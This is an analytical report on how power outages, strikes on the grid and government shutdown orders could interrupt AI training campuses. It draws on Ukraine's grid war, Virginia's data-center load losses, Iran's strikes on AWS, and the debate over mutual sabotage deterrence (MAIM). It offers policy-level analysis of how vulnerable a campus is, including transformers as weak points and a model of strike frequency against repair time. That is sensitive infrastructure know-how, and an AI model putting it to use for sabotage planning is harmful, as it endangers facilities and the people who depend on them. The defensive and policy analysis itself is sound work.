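Estimates of planned on-site power for data centers range from about 11 to almost 190 gigawatts. Martos, in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counts all US gas capacity in development that is meant to power data centers directly. The energy research firm BloombergNEF counts gas projects worldwide. Its total rose from 114 gigawatts in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says*, 2026) to 181 in November (EconoTimes, *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed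 Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers*, 2026). The lowest estimate comes from the risk analysis firm Occam Edge, which includes only projects where on-site power is the main supply (Axios, *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, 2026).

| Count | What it covers | Planned capacity | Built or under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, mid-2026 | 59 US data centers planning their own generation | About 90 GW | 2 GW operating, 1.1 GW under construction |
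| Martos, August 2026 | US gas plants meant to power data centers directly | 189 GW | 16.9 GW under construction |
| BloombergNEF, 2026 | Gas plants at data centers worldwide | 114 GW (March), 181 GW (November) | 2 GW operating (March) |
| Occam Edge, July 2026 | 12 projects with on-site power as the main supply | 10.6 GW | No figure |

The gap between 1.1 and 16.9 gigawatts under construction probably reflects different definitions of when construction starts. Thomas classes only 1.1 gigawatts of generation as under construction, but expects 7.8 gigawatts at campuses where builders are already working on some part of the site. The figures for operating plants agree much more closely. Thomas found about 2 gigawatts running at four sites in the United States in mid-2026. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* forecasts about 3 gigawatts in operation by the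 end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 a year later. A campus that runs entirely on its own plant is still unusual.

More than 80% of the announced on-site generation would burn natural gas, according to S&P Global. The usual design uses many small machines, such as truck-mounted generators, ship-type engines and turbines derived from aircraft engines. A campus with twenty 20-megawatt units loses 5% of its capacity when one fails, while a campus with a single 400-megawatt turbine would lose all of it. The gas normally comes by pipeline, and few sites could store enough to run for long without it.

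Such a plant is harder to run without a grid connection. Demand from AI training can jump or drop faster than any engine can follow, and there are no other users to absorb the change. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* names these swings as one of the main difficulties for on-site gas. Developers add batteries that respond in milliseconds. Many also plan to connect to the grid later and keep their gas units as backup, so a campus may be off-grid in its first years and unusually well protected against outages after that.

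A campus can also take power from a neighboring power plant. *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) describes this arrangement, called co-location, in which the data center connects on the power plant's side of the point where the plant joins the grid. Co-location became controversial in November 2024, when the US energy regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), refused to let a data center draw more power from a nuclear plant next door. E&E News' *FERC delivers firm guidance on electricity to AI industry* reports that people feared at the time that such deals would leave less power for the public and raise bills. FERC has since approved part of a new framework for co-location on the largest US regional grid.

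Many deals between technology companies and nuclear plants are only purchase contracts, so the number of campuses physically connected to a neighboring plant must be lower than the contracts suggest. Bernardi's *New data insights* counts 10 gigawatts of nuclear units with data center contracts, all in the United States. A company can buy a nuclear plant's output while its campus draws power from the ordinary grid far away, and that contract won't keep the servers running when the local substation fails.

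### The March 2026 pledge

Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), technology companies agreed to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation their data centers need. They also promised to pay for the grid upgrades their sites require and for the capacity reserved for them, whether or not they use it. TechInformed lists seven signatories (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and notes that the pledge is voluntary.

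The pledge is about household electricity bills, and its effect on security of supply is incidental. A signatory can comply by paying for a new power plant hundreds of kilometers away that feeds the shared grid. If the lines in between fail, the campus loses power no matter who owns the plant.

The signatories also agreed to make their backup generators available in a shortage "whenever possible". A campus might switch to its own generators to leave more grid power for others, but this would use up its stored fuel during the kind of emergency the generators were bought for. Companies in Texas may have no choice, because a 2025 state law that Thomas describes lets the grid operator disconnect users of more than 75 megawatts when the grid is under stress. Every AI campus exceeds that threshold. Ukrainian factories lost power in a similar way in the first winter of attacks.

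### Why training sites often have less backup

Cloud services usually need full backup because customers expect them to work constantly. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, usually needs it too, because users lose access when the servers stop. Training has no users waiting for answers. Thomas writes that a short interruption to training is expensive but that the run can resume afterwards.

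Based on the Cleanview revenue figure, a 500-megawatt campus would earn about $14–16 million a day. Losing power for one full day each year would cost it around 0.3% of its annual revenue. If installing diesel generators for the whole site delayed its opening by a month, the owner would lose as much revenue as 30 days of outages would cost. That delay isn't worthwhile on a reliable grid, so a developer may protect the cooling controls, network and storage and let the AI chips lose power during an outage.

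Some sites use other backup equipment in place of diesel generators. Gas units that powered a campus in its first years can become its backup once it connects to the grid. S&P Global lists reducing reliance on diesel among the main uses of batteries at data centers.

Training and inference are harder to separate at an actual campus. The same chips can train a model one month and serve customers the next, and many owners will want to keep that option. Demand for inference is also growing, so a campus built with little backup may add more later. A campus that does both kinds of work may have full backup for some buildings and none for others.

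### What an outage does to a training run

During training, thousands of chips repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Each step builds on the one before. The chips hold the current values in working memory, which is erased when the power goes off. Training software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint to permanent storage, containing the parameters and whatever else the run needs to continue.

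After an outage, staff load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. The total delay is roughly the length of the outage, plus the time to restart the campus and redo the lost work. If the software saves every 30 minutes, an outage at a random moment loses 15 minutes of work on average and 30 at most. If the batteries last a few minutes and the software reacts quickly enough, it can save a final checkpoint and lose almost nothing.

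At a campus without backup generators, many short outages delay a training run much more than a single outage of the same total length, because each one adds a restart and some lost work. If a restart takes two hours, one ten-hour outage delays the run by about 12 hours, while ten separate one-hour outages delay it by more than 32. Scheduled load shedding of the kind Ukraine uses would therefore delay a run by far more than the hours on the schedule. In an outage of several weeks, nearly all the delay comes from waiting for power.

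Restarting also requires the grid operator's cooperation. NERC warns that large loads must return gradually to keep the grid in balance. On a weak grid, a campus might have to wait for permission even after its own equipment is ready.

The chips normally survive an outage. They slow down or switch off when they get too hot, though the American Security Project warns that a cooling failure can damage hardware and sometimes destroy it. Some parts are also likely to fail when staff restart thousands of servers at once. Saved models survive on storage, and owners can keep copies elsewhere. A company could in principle load a saved model at another campus and carry on, but it would need a comparable number of chips there. Because demand for AI computing exceeds supply, it would probably have to interrupt other work to free them.

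### The Virginia events

Large groups of data centers in Virginia have suddenly switched from the grid to backup power at least three times since July 2024, all because of minor faults. On July 10, 2024, a part failed on a transmission line. Automatic switches tried several times to put the line back into service, and each fault made the voltage dip for less than a tenth of a second. In response, about 1,500 megawatts of data center load moved to backup, although the utility had not disconnected any of it.

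Most of the data centers then stayed off the grid for hours, although it had power throughout. A battery UPS normally returns the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. But at some sites, control equipment counts voltage dips and, after a set number, keeps the site on backup until staff switch it back by hand. NERC attributes most of the sustained loss, about 1,260 megawatts, to this arrangement.

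A similar event took about 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid in February 2025, and a much larger one followed on July 22, 2026, according to PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of twelve other states. A mechanical failure took a line out of service, and data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected. The loss of demand raised the grid's voltage, which made another 1,099 megawatts disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of these figures, perhaps because some load had already returned.

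PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes. The 3,800 megawatts lost were just under 4% of PJM's load at the time. On Ukraine's grid, that would have been almost a quarter of the peak demand expected in February 2026, and losing it all at once could have been dangerous. Six days before the PJM event, FERC had ordered NERC to draft the first binding reliability standards for data centers and similar loads by the end of 2026. Rules on how large a disturbance these loads must ride through without disconnecting are due only in 2027.

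These events are good evidence that backup power can take over thousands of megawatts of data center load without warning, but weak evidence about how data centers would handle a long outage. Staff could return to the grid whenever they chose, so nobody had to organize days of fuel deliveries. Many of the sites also probably serve cloud customers and have more backup than a training campus would.

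A somewhat longer outage hit an off-grid data center in Virginia in July 2026. Its gas turbines were out for 24 hours, and diesel generators kept it running, Axios reported. The same failure would have stopped an off-grid campus that had skipped full diesel backup to save money.

### Backup power in Ukraine's blackouts

Ukrainian businesses, such as Kyiv's food shops in the winter of 2025–2026, had to run their generators for much longer. DiXi Group reports that a standby generator's output can fall to 70% of its rated capacity at −10°C, that batteries can lose 30–50% of their charge in freezing weather, and that diesel turns to gel in extreme cold. At 70% output, a site that needs 100 megawatts would have to install about 143 megawatts of generators. The extra 43 megawatts is more than one or two spare generators usually provide.

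These figures should be applied to data centers with caution, because DiXi Group cites generator suppliers, including one supplier's advice on mobile units. The large generators at data centers usually stand in enclosures with engine heaters, so cold should reduce their output less. Wear is harder to avoid, because a standby generator that normally runs a few hours a year for tests will need oil, filters and repairs every few weeks in continuous use. Other machines must carry the load during that work. DiXi Group recommends that buyers specify backup for the worst winter conditions, including how long it can run without a break and how fuel will arrive when everyone else is buying it too.

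Telecom operators have to keep equipment powered at thousands of sites. DiXi Group notes that outages on the distribution grid disrupt communications immediately, even when the transmission grid is largely stable. Each mobile antenna needs its own batteries or generator, and crews have to bring fuel to each generator. A data center needs fuel at only one site, but its customers may be unable to connect to it if the local telecom network is down.

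Ukrainian ministries and banks reduced this dependence in 2022 by moving registers and customer data to cloud servers abroad. This works for services that need modest computing power and can run from anywhere. It would help an AI company much less, because the company could easily copy a checkpoint abroad but would struggle to find tens of thousands of available chips there.

Factories are a closer parallel to a training campus. DiXi Group found that energy-intensive companies did better when they moved production to the hours when electricity was available and used batteries or similar buffers for short gaps, rather than trying to replace all their lost power. This reduced their losses and left more power for other users. A training run could likewise save a checkpoint and pause before each scheduled outage, although it would still lose time at every restart.

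## What the Ukrainian record implies for an AI campus

Russia has been trying to cut power to a whole country. An attacker trying to stop one AI campus would have far fewer targets to hit, but the campus's owner would also have fewer to protect, and the surrounding grid could be many times larger than Ukraine's. Whether a campus is easier to black out than Ukraine depends mostly on its spare transformers, its on-site generation and what the government does in a shortage.

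### What favors the attacker

Ukrainian engineers could often restore power within hours because a city's users are spread over many substations, and each group needs only a little spare capacity elsewhere. A hypothetical 1-gigawatt campus needs all its power in one place. The distribution grid can't carry that much, so the backup has to be another transmission line that runs to the campus and has close to a gigawatt to spare. An owner who follows the N-1 rule can lose any one connection and still have enough power, but that is little help if an attacker disables several in one night. Russia hit 25 locations in a single attack in November 2025.

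However many lines supply a campus, the power has to pass through the campus's own transformers. Khakova and her co-authors write in a Modern War Institute article that lead times for large power transformers exceed 24 months and that there is no global stockpile. A campus that lost all its transformers and had no spares could therefore wait two years for grid power, even if its chips were undamaged. Ukraine could salvage parts from damaged substations, but a private company with one site has much less equipment to draw on.

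The attacker could also need far fewer strikes. Russia carried out more than 350 attacks on energy facilities in September and October 2026, and most Ukrainians still had power for part of the day. One successful strike a week on the same campus might keep it off the grid half the time.

### What favors the defender

Protecting a single campus is cheap compared with what the campus earns. If the 1-gigawatt campus has ten large transformers, sheltering all of them at Ukrainian prices of $3–12 million each would cost $30–120 million. The campus could earn about $30 million a day, so this is one to four days of revenue. Two spare transformers at $7 million each, the price of one Ukrainian transformer, would add about half a day. Ukraine, by contrast, had to ration shelters among well over a hundred large transformers.

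These shelters would not protect the campus from every attacker. Ukraine's level 2 design has a good record against drones, but it is not built to survive a direct missile hit, and a state that threatened another state's AI project would probably have missiles. The switches and lines around the transformers would also remain exposed, but a single site would need only a small stock of spares to replace them.

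Repair should also be easier when only one substation is damaged, because the government could send its best crews and any compatible spares there. But Ukraine's crews had years of practice, and a utility that had never worked under fire might need months to install a large transformer, as Ukraine's did in peacetime.

A campus with an on-site plant doesn't need the grid as long as the plant has fuel, but fuel supplies can also be attacked. Lapatina (2025), in *Russia and Ukraine Pummel Each Other’s Energy Infrastructure*, cites a report that a single attack on October 3, 2025, took out 60% of Ukraine's gas production capacity. A campus that draws gas from one pipeline still depends on a long supply line. Having both a grid connection and a plant is safer than having only one, because an attacker must disable both during the same period.

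### Who goes without power in a shortage

Russia's main success was causing a national electricity shortage. Such a shortage would stop an AI campus only if the government let the campus lose power, because the grid operator can disconnect other users instead. How much this burdens those users depends on the size of the grid.

In mid-January 2026, Ukraine could supply about 11 gigawatts and needed about 18. The shortage of about 7 gigawatts was worse than the government had planned for. Before the winter, the energy ministry had forecast 17.6 gigawatts of available capacity in its baseline scenario and a deficit of up to 6 gigawatts in an unfavorable one, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. A 1-gigawatt campus in Ukraine would have taken 9% of the 11 gigawatts. If the grid operator had shared the rest equally, everyone else would have had power for 13 hours and 20 minutes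 a day, down from 14 hours and 40 minutes without the campus.

The same calculation works for any grid. If other users need D gigawatts around the clock, keeping a 1-gigawatt campus on takes 1/D of a day's power from each of them, however deep the shortage is. The US Energy Information Administration reported that demand in the contiguous United States peaked at about 760 gigawatts in July 2025. China's National Energy Administration reported a peak of over 1,500 gigawatts that month. Any growth in demand since then makes the campus's share smaller.

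| Grid | Demand of other users | Campus compared with that demand | Supply each other user gives up per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, January 2026 | 18 GW | 5.6% | 80 minutes |
| Hypothetical region cut off from its neighbors | 20 GW | 5% | 72 minutes |
| United States (contiguous) | 760 GW | 0.13% | 2 minutes |
| China | 1,500 GW | 0.07% | 1 minute |

Two minutes a day without power is a small sacrifice for a project that a government considers vital to national security. But if the government wanted to protect the whole industry, keeping fifty such campuses on would leave other US users without power for about an hour and a half a day, and they might object well before outages got that long. The government would probably choose a few campuses to keep on and let the others lose power.

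Creating a shortage that deep in the United States would also take an enormous campaign. Ukraine was missing about 39% of the power it needed, which for the US would be close to 300 gigawatts. In 2024, Russia launched roughly 75 to 160 weapons for each gigawatt lost. At that rate, a US shortage of the same depth would take between 22,000 and 48,000 weapons. An attacker would also have to destroy the country's spare generating capacity before any shortage began. The estimate is very rough, but an attacker trying to stop one campus would not choose this method.

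Priority can't keep a campus running when the whole grid fails, as happened to Kyiv's metro on January 31, 2026, or when the lines into its region are down. Lapatina describes Russia's approach in late 2025 as an attempt to disable the energy sector region by region and to split the country's east from its west. An attacker who did this around a campus would cut it off from a 760-gigawatt grid and leave it in something like the table's 20-gigawatt region, where favoring the campus means deep cuts for other customers, or leave no supply to ration.

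Under existing rules, such as the Texas law of 2025, an AI campus could also be among the first users to lose power. That makes sense in peacetime, when hospitals need power more urgently than training runs do. A government that wanted the campus to be among the last to lose power in a war would have to change the order of disconnection, preferably before the first strike.

### A simple model of repeated strikes

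If rationing doesn't stop the campus, the attacker has to cut the campus's own grid connection and keep it cut. If repairs take R days and the next disabling strike comes T days after power is restored, the campus has no grid power for R/(R + T) of the time.

Three days is a reasonable value for R if spares are at hand. Ukraine's grid operator said that installing a large transformer takes three or four days, and OSW (2024), a Polish state-funded think tank, says that repairing substations and lines takes a few days or weeks with enough spare parts. If R is 3 days, a campus disabled by a strike every 30 days is without grid power 10% of the time (3/30), and a strike every 6 days raises that to 50% (3/6). DiXi Group's count of mass attacks on Ukraine's energy system implies about one every 13 days in 2025 and early 2026. If each of those had disabled the same campus, it would have been off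 the grid 23% of the time.

Backup power that lasts B days cuts the campus's downtime from R days to R − B days per strike, provided the owner refuels it before the next one. If each strike causes a three-day outage, two days of backup leave the campus dark for one day per strike. That is 3.3% of the time if strikes come every 30 days, and 17% if they come every 6 days.

An on-site plant that carries part of the load also makes the backup fuel last longer. If the plant supplies a third of the campus's power, the diesel generators have to supply only two-thirds, so fuel for two days lasts three. That covers the whole repair, and the campus loses nothing. In a longer outage, the plant can still run a third of the computers after the fuel runs out.

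| Scenario | No backup | Two days of backup | Two days of backup and a plant for a third of the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-day repair, strike every 30 days | 10% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 3-day repair, strike every 13 days | 23% | 8% | 0% |
| 3-day repair, strike every 6 days | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| 14-day repair, strike every 30 days | 47% | 40% | 24% |
| One strike, no spare transformer, first year | 100% | 99% | 66% |

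The percentages are the share of computing time the campus loses, with a campus running at one-third power counted as losing two-thirds. Backup greatly reduces the loss when repairs take three days but hardly changes it when they take a year. An owner who already has two days of backup may therefore do better to buy a spare transformer than a third day of fuel. Unless a strike destroys something the defender can't replace quickly, the attacker has to keep striking. A strike every 6 days means about 60 successful attacks a year on another country's territory, which any government would treat as war.

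### Where the model fails

The model treats R and T as independent, but in Ukraine frequent strikes also slowed repairs. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that repeat strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish repairing it. The model assumes that every repair finishes before the next strike. If strikes always come before repairs are finished, power never returns and the loss is 100%, whatever the formula gives.

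Whether strikes come at regular intervals matters less. Suppose they come at random, every 6 days on average, and each one restarts the three-day repair. The campus then has grid power only if there was no strike in the previous three days, which has a probability of e^(−3/6), or about 61%. The outage share is 39%, lower than the 50% for regular strikes, because some strikes hit equipment that is already out of service. If strikes come every 30 days on average, the share is 9.5% instead of 10%.

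Refueling is a bigger problem. Refilling two days of diesel storage at a 1-gigawatt campus takes about 400 large tanker trucks. That is 15 trucks a day if strikes come a month apart, but over 130 a day if only three days separate restoration from the next strike, when other users may be competing for the same fuel. The 17% for a strike every 6 days is therefore probably too optimistic. The zeros in the last column also depend on the fuel, and on the plant surviving and having gas.

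The model also counts every strike as disabling the connection, but air defense, shelters and a second connection all reduce the number that do. If only one attack in three succeeds, an attacker has to attack every other day to disable the connection every 6 days. A campus that can switch to an intact line within hours may not lose any computing time, because its batteries or generators supply power in the meantime. Restarts add to the loss, but a few hours of lost work after each outage are minor next to a three-day repair.

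It is uncertain which of these errors is largest. The model is most useful for comparing defenses and much less useful for predicting how long a particular campus would be down.

### Ukraine's strikes on Russia's grid

Ukraine's grid is small compared with those of the countries that have most of the world's AI campuses. Russia's grid is several times larger than Ukraine's, and Ukraine has been striking it since the autumn of 2025. Those strikes offer a partial test of how well the lessons from Ukraine apply to larger grids.

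Ukraine at first treated power plants and substations as secondary targets. Lapatina counts more than 60 Ukrainian attacks between August and October 2025, mainly on refineries, oil depots, pumping stations and export terminals. *15 Strikes in 15 Days*, from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, lists at least 15 strikes on energy facilities between mid-October and November 1, most of them on high-voltage substations and thermal power plants. These strikes caused emergency blackouts in at least seven regions and disabled or damaged 1.5–2 gigawatts of generating capacity, according to the open-source channel that Militarnyi cites.

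Militarnyi equates this 1.5–2 gigawatts of capacity with 3–4% of Russia's electricity production, but the correct share is about 1.1–1.5%, since Russia generates roughly 1,200 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 137 gigawatts. Some of Militarnyi's other figures are also doubtful. For example, it reports that a boiler shutdown in the town of Klintsy left 300,000 residents without heat, but the town has fewer than 100,000. The capacity total is plausible but is best treated as an upper estimate from a source that favors Ukraine.

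Even if the reported loss of 2 gigawatts is accurate, its effect on Russia as a whole was small. The same loss would have been 11% of Ukraine's winter demand. In Russia it caused local outages, which were mostly short where Militarnyi gives a duration. In Oryol, more than 100,000 consumers lost electricity and heat for 12 to 18 hours after two hits on a thermal plant. Outages were worse near the border. Enikos (2026), a Greek news site citing Reuters, reported that drone attacks on Belgorod left tens of thousands of residents without power and heat for days.

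A year later, Russia's energy minister, Sergei Tsivilyov, told President Putin that the grid was stable, with daily attacks on energy infrastructure but no systemic failures (Life.ru, *Цивилёв доложил Путину об устойчивой работе энергосистемы России*, 2026). He had every reason to say so, but the claim is credible in the narrow sense that a national blackout would have been hard to hide. Other officials sounded more worried. A week earlier, Deputy Prime Minister Marat Khusnullin had called getting through the winter under drone attack the most important question, especially in border regions. *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that a draft decree from Tsivilyov's own ministry describes sabotage damage as directly affecting electricity and heat output.

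Russia's preparations resemble Ukraine's. Tsivilyov said that power companies had built up a larger emergency reserve of transformers, switches and other equipment that takes a long time to make, RIA Novosti reported. The agency also reported that the ministry had worked through different scenarios and developed a model for keeping the system running when individual sites fail. The state set aside over 42 billion rubles in 2026 for grid repairs, special vehicles and equipment reserves. That is about $510 million at the November 2026 exchange rate, or a little over half of what Ukraine had spent on shelters at transmission substations alone by late 2025. Moscow therefore seems to have taken the threat seriously but not to have expected damage on Ukraine's scale.

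RIA Novosti's *Глава Минэнерго рассказал о мерах повышения надежности энергосистемы России* (2026) quotes Tsivilyov as saying that Russia is giving critically important users their own supply, separate from the grid, along with backup routes, mobile generators and storage. He did not name the users. A government could do the same for an AI campus it considered critical.

Occupied Crimea is the exception to Russia's resilience. It depends on a few power plants and a few connections to the mainland. Chapple reports in *Crimea Goes Dark As Ukrainian Drones Target Electrical Grid* that a week of Ukrainian drone strikes in the summer of 2026 caused blackouts across much of the peninsula, and that 19 cities and settlements still had no power on July 7. NV's *Crimea to face dark, cold winter after Ukrainian strikes* estimates that only a quarter of Crimea's generating capacity was left by the end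 of August.

Radio Svoboda's *ЗСУ розпочали нову хвилю ударів по енергетиці окупованого Криму* (2026) reported that Ukraine paused these strikes for about six weeks and then resumed them. The Insider's *Sevastopol struggles to provide promised “two hours of power out of eight”* (2026) reported that in early November the authorities in Sevastopol, Crimea's largest city, could not keep even to a schedule of two hours with power and six without. Even that schedule means no power 75% of the time. A week later, some areas of Crimea had no electricity for 20 hours a day, or 83% of the time, according to The Insider's *Summer was nothing compared to this* (2026).

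Ukraine thus got very different results from striking Russia's grid and Crimea's in the same year. The grids' size and number of connections probably explain much of the difference. Crimea is also closer to Ukraine, so more weapons can reach it, and Ukraine struck its grid in a sustained campaign. The Russian government may also care less about outages in Crimea than in Russia's large cities. An AI campus has a connection to the grid as narrow as Crimea's, but the grid behind it may be even larger than Russia's. Strikes on that wider grid would probably affect the campus as little as Ukraine's strikes affected Moscow. Strikes on the campus's own connection could work as well as they did in Sevastopol, unless the campus has spare equipment and its own power plant.

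Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukraine from attacking Russia's power supply, but this is weak evidence about a similar strike in peacetime, because the two countries were already fighting a full-scale war. A state that attacked a nuclear-armed country's AI campus in peacetime would risk starting a war, a risk that Ukraine, already under invasion, did not have to consider in the same way.

### Disconnection by order

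The host country's government can turn off the campus's power without using weapons. The grid operator first tells the campus to reduce its load, which gives the staff time to save their work and the grid time to adjust. It then opens the switches at the campus substation. The outage lasts until the government lifts the order, and power can return the same day because no transformers have been damaged.

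In the model, the government sets R itself. It doesn't need to repeat anything, and neither shelters nor spare transformers protect the campus from it. Officials can also exempt buildings that serve hospitals or banks, if they know in advance which ones those are.

If a campus has its own power, a shutdown order has to cover every source of power, not just the grid connection, and somebody has to check that the machines have stopped. The grid operator cannot disconnect a fully off-grid campus, so the government would need to close the gas supply or send inspectors.

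Some current policies unintentionally make it harder to shut down a campus by cutting its power. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge encourages companies to bring their own generation, and Ireland requires new data centers to provide generating capacity to match their demand. Both policies are meant to protect other electricity users, but a campus that can run without the grid is also less affected if the grid operator is ordered to disconnect it. Governments that want to keep the ability to cut a campus's power could write it into the connection agreement or the permit for the on-site plant before the campus opens, while the owner still needs their approval.

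Most existing powers to disconnect large users are meant to protect the grid. The Texas law applies when the grid is under stress, and it would not obviously allow officials to stop a training run because they thought the model was dangerous. An order for that purpose would need its own legal basis, and the owner could challenge it in court. Cutting the power would stop only the computers at that site. The company could load a saved model at another campus, possibly in another country, unless the order covered the model as well.

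The main limitation is that the host government has to want the project stopped. It may want this if a company breaks national rules, or if it has signed an agreement with other states and intends to keep it. Such an agreement could commit each side to disconnect any campus that broke the agreed limits. Foreign inspectors could verify compliance from electricity meters and gas flows, since a gigawatt campus uses too much power to hide easily. MAIM deals with the opposite case, in which the government supports the project and refuses to stop it. That government would also control the repair crews, the spare transformers and the order in which users lose power.

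## Cutting the power compared with striking the data center

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduced the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in retaliation.

### The MAIM argument and its ladder of sabotage

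Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state might gain an overwhelming military lead if it built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, with no rival close behind. Even nuclear-armed states might be unable to resist it. Its rivals would see this coming and would rather sabotage the project than accept the result. If the leading state expects sabotage, it has less to gain from racing ahead, so it slows down or negotiates. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, and they want governments to keep the projects vulnerable.

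Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and estimates how likely each is. The first is that China expects a US superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%). The second is that China then sabotages US projects enough to delay them by at least six months (60%). The third is that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. The six-month delay is a useful standard for judging power cuts, since most of the outages in Ukraine lasted hours or days.

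Delaney also lists possible acts of sabotage in ascending order of severity:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centers
2. Covert sabotage of data centers, including their cables and grid connections
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centers and grid infrastructure
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would damage electronics over a wide area

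Attacks on the power supply appear at steps 2 and 4, both times alongside attacks on the data centers themselves. The order of the steps depends on the weapon and how openly the attacker uses it, and hardly at all on whether the target is a transformer or a server hall. If a government fired a missile at a substation to show restraint, the other side could therefore treat the attack like any other missile strike.

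### Red lines, visibility and effectiveness

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM would deter as reliably as nuclear weapons do. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step clearly justifies an attack. Rivals may also be unable to tell how dangerous a project is, even if they can see the buildings. An attack might fail, because the owner can rebuild the data center or continue training elsewhere. It could also start a war, and they point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

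A defender of MAIM answered in the comments below their article that thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research would be one usable red line. Such a project would probably take months, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt it. Delaney adds that vague red lines can deter too. NATO countries have never specified exactly what a Russian jet must do before they shoot it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. On visibility, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival AI projects, and that cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on them.

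These replies are stronger on red lines and visibility than on effectiveness. Cutting the power also requires the attacker to know how much fuel, on-site generation and spare equipment the campus has. After the strike, the attacker has to find out whether the chips have stopped, because a campus cut off from the grid may be running on its own generators. If the dangerous phase of a project lasts months, an outage of a few days would barely interrupt it.

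### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

There is now some evidence on direct strikes as well. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another landed near an AWS data center in Bahrain and damaged it. According to AWS statements quoted by Fortune (2026), the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply to the equipment, and water used to suppress fires caused further damage in some places.

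These were cloud sites, not large training campuses. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on them. AWS groups its data centers into regions and splits each region into "availability zones" that are meant to fail independently. The drones hit two of the three zones in the Emirates region, according to Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. Salvos cause the same problem for a grid planned under the N-1 rule, which requires it to withstand the loss of any single component.

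Banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf were disrupted for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). 404 Media reported that AWS advised customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. Customers could do this much faster than AWS could repair the buildings. AWS expected from the start that repairs would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

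Later in March, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again, The Jerusalem Post reported. On April 1 an Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations there, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). A second availability zone failed that month, which took the whole Bahrain region offline. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (bne IntelliNews, 2026).

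At the end of April, AWS said that restoring its cloud region in the Emirates would take several more months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services were still listed as disrupted, although AWS said that some customers' workloads were running normally. The danger to staff probably slowed the work. Amazon said in a statement on Bahrain that it was putting staff safety first during the recovery.

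On September 15, AWS gave up trying to restore resources and data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). AWS continued work on the other two zones, and its next update on Bahrain was due in early 2027. Most customers had already resumed operations in other regions, according to an AWS statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

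AWS has not said how many servers it lost, and data can be unrecoverable even if some of the machines still work. The results also varied. Of the two zones that drones hit directly in March, one is beyond recovery and AWS was still working on the other in September. Only Bahrain's region went completely offline, even though the first drone there had missed.

Iran was still attacking Bahrain in late November, so any repairs there would be exposed to further strikes, as in Ukraine. Outlook India's *Iran Attacks Bahrain* (2026) reported a fire at a civilian industrial facility but did not mention a data center.

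### Lost time and lost hardware

| | Cutting the power | Striking the data center |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner loses | Computing time, and perhaps transformers or lines | Servers, buildings, and any data without a copy elsewhere |
| Duration | Hours or days with spares, possibly two years without | More than six months in the Gulf, and partly permanent |
| Reversibility | Computers can restart when power returns | The owner has to rebuild and buy new hardware |
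| Repetition | Every few days or weeks if repairs are quick | Perhaps none, though Iran struck Bahrain more than once |
| Use of a warning | Owner can save work and stock up on fuel and spares | Staff can leave and copy data, but most chips stay |
| Harm to others | Users who share the damaged lines or substation | Workers at the site and users of its services |

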